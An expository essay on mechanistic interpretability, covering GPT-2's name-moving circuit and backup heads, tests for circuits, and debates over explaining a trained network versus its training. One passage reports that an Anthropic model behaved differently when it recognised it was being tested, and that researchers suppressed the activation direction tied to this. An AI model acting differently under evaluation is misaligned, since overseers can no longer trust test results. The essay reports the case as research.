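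3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

When the researchers then removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, much less than expected. Other heads had begun to copy the name, including some that had done something different before. Wang and colleagues called these backup name movers and added eight of them to the circuit. They guess that the backups come from dropout in training, which favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

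They also proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average lead of the right name when everything outside the stated part is replaced by average values. The symbol $\setminus$ means "without".

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit does about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness.** The two stay alike under further damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
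- **Minimality.** Every component $v$ matters in some situation. There is a set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference to $F(C \setminus K)$.

Suppose a model has two routes to the right name, and either route alone gives the same lead of 4 as both together. A circuit with only the first route is perfectly faithful, since its lead matches the model's. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's lead drops to 0 while the model's stays at 4, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both routes is complete. It is also minimal, because each route makes a difference of 4 once the other is removed.

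The circuit found in GPT-2 had a lead 0.46 below the full model's, which is 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came closer, with a gap of 0.1, but it was plainly less complete, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse account.

The larger circuit passed the completeness test for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. When the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead. So the circuit is still missing something, and the researchers couldn't tell what from the sets they found. The analysis also left the MLPs running, and GPT-2 can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

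Whether an account has to include backup heads depends on the claim. An account of how the undamaged model picks "Mary" could reasonably leave out a backup head that normally does something else, since that head isn't part of the process. But anyone who says that the name movers are necessary, or who hopes to remove an ability by removing its circuit, has to include the backups.

### How hard is the search?

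The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of components. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million subsets, so a full test of completeness at one subset per second would take about two years. The model's 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets, any of which might be a circuit. A larger model, or a description that divided the heads into smaller components, would have even more.

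*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines many versions of the problem of finding circuits in simple multilayer networks, such as finding a smallest circuit that does what the network does. Many of these are intractable, which means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. Several remain intractable even when only approximate answers are required, though some more modest questions are tractable. Méloux and colleagues take hardness results like these as a sign that research on mechanisms may have fundamental limits.

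However, these worst-case results show only that no fast method works on every network, not that fast methods fail on trained networks. Finding the best weights is also intractable in the worst case, even for very small networks, yet training routinely finds good ones. Explaining an ability also doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. Wang and colleagues found a useful circuit without an exhaustive search because they could trace effects back from the output.

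The hardness results rule out a general guarantee for fast circuit-finding methods. Such a method will sometimes miss a smaller or better circuit, and there may be no indication that it has. Checking a given circuit for faithfulness takes little compute, so a bad circuit is often easy to expose. Wang and colleagues' account had problems with completeness, which takes much more compute to check.

### Other prompts

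Wang and colleagues built all their sentences from 15 templates. To test what their account could predict, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors on these passages. It gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

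This is a success for the account, though Wang and colleagues concede that one could have thought of these sentences without it. In the new sentences, the heads that reduce attention to the repeated name also attended to the second "Mary", which the earlier sentences didn't contain. The researchers hadn't studied that behaviour, and their account couldn't fully explain the model's mistakes.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that this sort of gap is common because researchers claim more than their experiments support. An ablation can show that removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only one responsible or that it would matter for other prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuits proved brittle when the prompts changed.

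Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so a magnet is needed to distinguish them. Similarly, two accounts of a network may agree on every prompt and intervention tried so far. They want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used and which rival accounts the evidence has not ruled out.

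A narrow circuit can still be a good explanation, because a capability is always success over some range of inputs. An account of how GPT-2 handles 15 templates may be right about those templates, but it would be a mistake to present it as an account of how GPT-2 keeps track of people in a text. If circuits vary with the prompt because the model uses different heads for different prompts, better methods will only reveal a longer list of circuits, as with the many narrow rules for arithmetic.

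### If computing were free

Geiger and colleagues ask what would happen if neuroscientists could record and alter every cell in a brain. Many philosophers and scientists have argued that we would still be far from understanding thought. Researchers who study neural networks can already record and alter every unit, though their experiments take computing time. Imagining unlimited computing time as well is a good way to distinguish obstacles that exist in principle from the shortcomings of present tools.

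With unlimited computing power, researchers could remove every combination of attention heads and find all the backups, so redundancy would no longer be hard to explain. They could also search every circuit, so the hardness results would no longer matter. Variation between random seeds would be less of a problem, because they could train thousands of sparse autoencoders and keep the features that recur. But if part of the activation space has no preferred directions, more training runs would not find any.

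More computing power would hardly reduce non-uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues had already tried every circuit in their XOR network and found many that worked. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is about which mappings exist, so a faster computer would only find them sooner. Reducing non-uniqueness requires either an assumption about how networks represent things or a stricter standard for explanations.

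The range of inputs can be too large for any computer to test in full, though it is finite and so not strictly an obstacle of principle. Anyone can test a network on all the sums modulo 113, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Covering all those prompts would require a proof that deals with many at once, and so far researchers have managed that only for very small networks.

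## Whether to explain the trained network or its training

The code that trains a network can fit on a few pages, while the trained network may have billions of weights and a mechanism that nobody can state in full. Some researchers conclude that we should explain the training rather than the trained network. Others reply that someone who knows only the training recipe still doesn't know how the network does anything.

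### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that we understand something when we can describe it compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights.

They illustrate the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Whichever few rules a player starts with, the remaining rules still greatly affect how well they play, and people have largely failed to explain good play in books.

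Lillicrap and Kording also point to the number of possible games. If a game of Go has 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, there are $100^{800} = 10^{1600}$ games, and a rule that excludes half of them still leaves about $10^{1599.7}$. This part of the argument is weak, because a task can have a huge number of cases and still have a short solution. Addition modulo a million has a trillion possible pairs of inputs, but the trigonometric method would need only about three times as many frequencies as it does for a modulus of 113.

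Their better argument is that much of the information in a capable network comes from a complicated world. No general principle implies, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them, so a network that uses such facts about thousands of kinds of object has to store them. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were not readable.

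However, this shows only that the facts take up space. The procedure for using them may still be short, just as a dictionary has many entries but a simple rule for finding a word. An induction head, for example, uses the same lookup procedure whatever tokens the prompt contains. An explanation of how a network could possibly learn from its prompt needs to describe that procedure, but it doesn't need to list every fact the network stores.

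The recipe isn't short either if it includes the data. GPT-3's training text had more tokens than the network has weights, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could grasp a whole training set by hearing it read aloud. But an engineer can build a working network from the code and a rough description of the data, such as "a million labelled photographs", and can vary the recipe to build others, which no rough description of the weights allows. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a good enough description of a finished network would let people write one without training it.

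### A circuit written by hand

One part of a network has passed that test. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images:

1. They generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect.
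2. They started from neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back to the input.
3. They tested those neurons on artificial curves with different fills and colours, to check that the neurons weren't responding to particular curved objects.
4. One of the researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand. It responded to images much as the original did.

The curve-detecting circuit has about 50,000 weights but takes only a few sentences to describe. Simple edge filters combine into lines and rough curves, which combine into full curves. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers needn't study every weight in a large network, because patterns recur. In InceptionV1, for instance, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles.

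*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) draws a broader reason for optimism from biology. Limits on energy, space and materials led organisms to evolve recurring parts that biologists can study, even though natural selection did not favor organisms for being understandable. The paper acknowledges that most work on mechanisms had been on small or toy models.

Lillicrap and Kording could accept the result for curves, since they expect short descriptions to work where the world is simple. The later layers of InceptionV1 have to recognise whole objects, and nobody has written those layers by hand.

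Knowing a network's mechanisms also helps predict what it will do with unusual input. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When an apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary testing had not revealed this mistake. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other cases. Someone who thought hard about the training data might have guessed it too, because pictures on the web that contain a word often have captions that use it, but that guess would not have shown which neurons to change.

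Williams and colleagues also emphasise intervention, because a mechanistic explanation shows where someone could alter a behaviour. Researchers can then ask how each part works, as biologists explain a neuron's firing by the channels in its membrane. But these lower-level explanations never explain the training. For example, researchers can work out from the weights how an attention head copies a token, but not why training produced such a head.

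### Complete or useful descriptions

Researchers who study mechanisms disagree about how much of a network they need to explain. Barez and colleagues call the two sides ambitious and pragmatic. Ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole model, because an unexplained part could hide a dangerous failure. They accept that current tools fall far short of this goal, and propose starting with loose tests for explanations and making them stricter as methods improve.

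Pragmatic researchers choose problems whose solutions would help make future models safe, and use whatever method works. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and suppressed that direction to see how the model behaved without it. They could do this without explaining how the model recognised a test.

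The better approach depends on the claim. A partial description can show that a model uses a certain method, or answer a how-possible question, just as the ladder explained how the catch was possible. But someone who claims that nothing in a model could produce a certain behaviour has to account for the parts they haven't studied. The backup heads in GPT-2 show how easily such a claim could be wrong. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore a bigger problem for ambitious researchers than for pragmatic ones.

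### Leftovers from training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks both groups pay too little attention to a network's past. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Saphra recalls that Europeans once saw how eagerly birds fed cuckoo chicks and thought the birds felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in their nests. People had to consider how the cuckoo's habit evolved to see that it was exploiting the other birds. Saphra thinks researchers who look only at finished networks are likely to invent similarly pleasing stories.

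The main example concerns image classifiers in which some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra explains that the network performs better if researchers prevent such neurons from developing, even though they look like an obvious part of how it recognises cats. Like the human tailbone, these neurons are vestigial, and later work traced them to an early stage of training.

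Saphra warns that trying to find this out by removing the neurons from the finished network can mislead researchers. If switching off a neuron makes a model bad at French, the neuron may be part of how the model produces French, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts. Switching it off may also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it behaves erratically for unrelated reasons.

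Saphra suggests also checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly produces appear at the same time in training. Several things can appear together by coincidence, and Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions. The essay also allows that some functions are obvious without any history: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". (The last is a joke about an ancient mistake.)

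Saphra's own research includes a case where copies of models saved during training were indispensable. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that handled new kinds of example differently. The finished models alone could not show whether the clusters were separate endpoints or whether one consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. Copies saved at several points showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

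The cat neurons are a good reason not to trust a mechanism just because it looks sensible. It can still make sense to look for mechanisms, because a correct account of those classifiers would describe how the neurons affect the final answer, including any harm they do.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, turns this view into a research programme with three increasingly difficult goals. They are to predict a model's properties before training ends, to intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties researchers want. The paper cautions that meeting these goals is evidence of understanding but doesn't guarantee it, since someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs without knowing what causes it.

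Research on memorisation comes closest to what they want. One group predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that came later in training. The group's first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Nobody can yet reliably predict, without training a large model, which passages it will memorise.

### A physics of training

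Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict average quantities, such as the loss, without following every weight. They point to simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, to the simpler behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite width, and to regularities that hold across many real networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of circuits to biology, and expect each to help the other.

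Lillicrap and Kording had doubted a similar comparison. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Brain cells may each be unique and carry traces of everything that has happened since birth, and the same could be true of a network's units. Both positions can be right, because they address different questions. Lillicrap and Kording were denying that a few averages could tell us how a network or a brain performs a complicated task. Simon and colleagues mostly want to predict how training goes, and say that their theory shouldn't try to describe everything.

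The best-known success is predicting a language model's final loss fairly accurately from its size and the computation used in training. Predicting a particular ability is harder. According to Barez and colleagues, one proposed explanation is that a model learns many small abilities, each suddenly. If there were a thousand, each lowering the average loss by 0.001, the loss would appear to fall smoothly, and its curve wouldn't show when the model learned to add.

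Predictions about one ability need more specific evidence. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. The researchers measured how this shift depended on the amount of extra data, and could then predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation. They didn't need to know how any of the models did the task.

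Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or handcrafted systems. These include many of the networks whose mechanisms researchers know best, so the two approaches have so far had their clearest successes on different kinds of network.

### Measuring how structure forms

Developmental interpretability tries to connect the two approaches by studying how mechanisms form during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares this work to embryology and the study of finished networks to anatomy. Researchers in the field ask how a circuit works, but also how it arose and which other circuits it competed with.

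One of its main tools is the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Start from a trained network and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than $\epsilon$. In simple cases, when $\epsilon$ is small,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Take a network with two weights and let $x$ and $y$ be the distances from their trained values. If the loss rises by $x^2 + y^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If it rises by $x^2$ alone, $y$ doesn't matter, and the acceptable settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold.

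In cases like these, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent changes to the weights that affect the loss. The toy network that picks the larger of two numbers has six weights. Doubling the weights into the copying unit and halving the weight out of it doesn't change the network's output, and the same is true of the difference unit. That leaves four independent changes that matter, so with squared error as the loss, $\lambda = 2$. Two networks with the same loss can have different values of $\lambda$, and the one with the lower value is simpler in this sense.

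Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ for large networks by sampling nearby weight settings, and can repeat the estimate throughout training. In transformers, the trend in these estimates changes around the times when known structures form. But a change in $\lambda$ doesn't show which structure is forming, and Barez and colleagues report that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers find a change after training and match it to an event they already know about. Nobody has yet used $\lambda$ to predict such an event.

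Kendiukhov argues that by studying development, researchers could notice a dangerous ability forming and intervene, whereas analysing a finished model reveals the ability only after it has formed. This is still a hope, as Barez and colleagues know of no published system that monitors training, intervenes and checks the result at scale.

### Ten runs of one recipe

If the same training procedure can produce different networks, explaining the procedure may not explain any particular network. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much language models vary in *PolyPythias*. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

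Accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in their loss. Abilities appeared at similar stages, and information about grammar and meaning developed along similar paths inside the models.

The models agreed much less on individual questions. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

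$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. On two science tests, $\kappa$ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so two models would give the same answer to about 62.5% of the questions. The recipe can therefore explain why a model of a given size gets a certain share of questions right, but often not why it gets a particular question right. The largest model in this experiment was small by current standards, and much larger models may vary less.

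Two models with similar scores may also use different mechanisms. In research that Biderman and colleagues review, the general method often stays the same across training stages and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. The layers most involved in working out a word's sense also vary between seeds. An explanation that refers to neuron 347 in layer 8 is therefore too specific to apply to another run, but "an earlier head passes on the preceding token" may still hold.

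Sometimes the method a network learns varies between training runs. In the addition experiment, some seeds produced models that could handle longer sums and others didn't. The training recipe then explains only how likely each outcome is. Saphra regards this variation as useful. If runs differ only in their seed, and a certain attention pattern occurs mainly in those that generalise well, this is better evidence that the pattern is linked to generalisation than a single model can provide.

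The converse objection is that a mechanism found in one network may not show what another training run would produce. Kästner and Crook expect some mechanisms to carry over, because systems that do complex tasks efficiently should tend to find similar solutions. This is a reason to look for the same mechanism in other networks, but studying one network can't show which parts of its mechanism will recur. For example, Nanda and colleagues fully explained how one network does modular addition, but their explanation didn't show which frequencies a network trained from another random seed would use.

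Even so, a mechanism can guide predictions about training. Olsson and colleagues' account of induction heads led them to try smeared keys, which let newly trained one-layer models learn in context. They had to assume that training would produce the circuit once the architecture allowed it, which the mechanism did not guarantee.

### Is training itself understood?

Lillicrap and Kording say that we "undeniably understand" the training code. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, agree that researchers have full access to the code, but deny that this access is enough to understand training. They require pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general consequences of a choice without running the whole computation and to use that knowledge to control the result.

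They compare training to other complex systems, in which a tiny difference at the start can grow. Take the rule

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

The tenth value is about 0.53 when the starting value is 0.51, and about 0.996 when it is 0.52. The rule is easy to understand, but hardly anyone could guess these results without calculating them.

Stein and Raidl identify three properties of training that make it similarly hard to foresee:

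- **Starting weights.** Changing how widely the random starting weights are spread can decide whether training succeeds at all. In one experiment, such choices changed the error on new examples by up to 12%.
- **Feedback.** Each update to a weight depends on all the other weights, and changes the conditions for the next update. For realistic networks, researchers lack a usable formula for the path the weights take, so they have to run experiments and generalise from the results.
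- **Data.** In another experiment, an invisible change to one training image altered a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples can matter too.

Biderman and colleagues give an example of this lack of foresight. Suppose a developer wants the proportion of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the real proportion. Training on images with the same proportions isn't enough, and no known training method reliably produces this result.

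This is a good reply to Lillicrap and Kording, since a short recipe is much less informative if nobody can predict what it will produce. But Stein and Raidl's evidence about starting weights comes from comparing different ways of choosing them. Van der Wal and colleagues kept the method fixed, changed only the random draws, and found that average accuracy was stable. Engineers can also reuse some training settings from small models in large ones, which removes some of the guesswork.

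Stein and Raidl argue that some of the difficulty may be irreducible, because a network that was insensitive to its data couldn't learn from it. They also suggest that describing training in less detail might simplify the problem. Learning mechanics already does this, and its success in predicting loss suggests that training can be unpredictable in detail but still fairly predictable on average.

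### What each explanation lets people do

| What is explained | What it helps predict | What it helps change |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism in one network | How that network will handle unfamiliar inputs, such as CLIP and labelled apples | That network's internal values or weights |
| The training recipe | Whether another run is likely to have the ability | The data, architecture or objective of the next run |
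| The history of one run | Some results of the rest of the run, such as how much the model will memorise | The remaining training |
| The average behaviour of training | The loss of a larger model | The model's size, training settings and computing budget |

Knowing how a model is trained can be enough to intervene successfully. O'Brien and colleagues kept models from learning hazardous biology by filtering their training text, without knowing how the models would have stored it. But this requires training the model again, which may be impossible for someone who has only the finished model. Suppressing part of the finished model is much quicker, although backup components may take over that part's function.

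Researchers can also design training to make a mechanism easier to find in the trained network. Barez and colleagues describe a method called gradient routing, in which text about a chosen subject can update only weights that the researchers picked beforehand. Most of what the network learns about that subject ends up in those weights, which the researchers can switch off after training.
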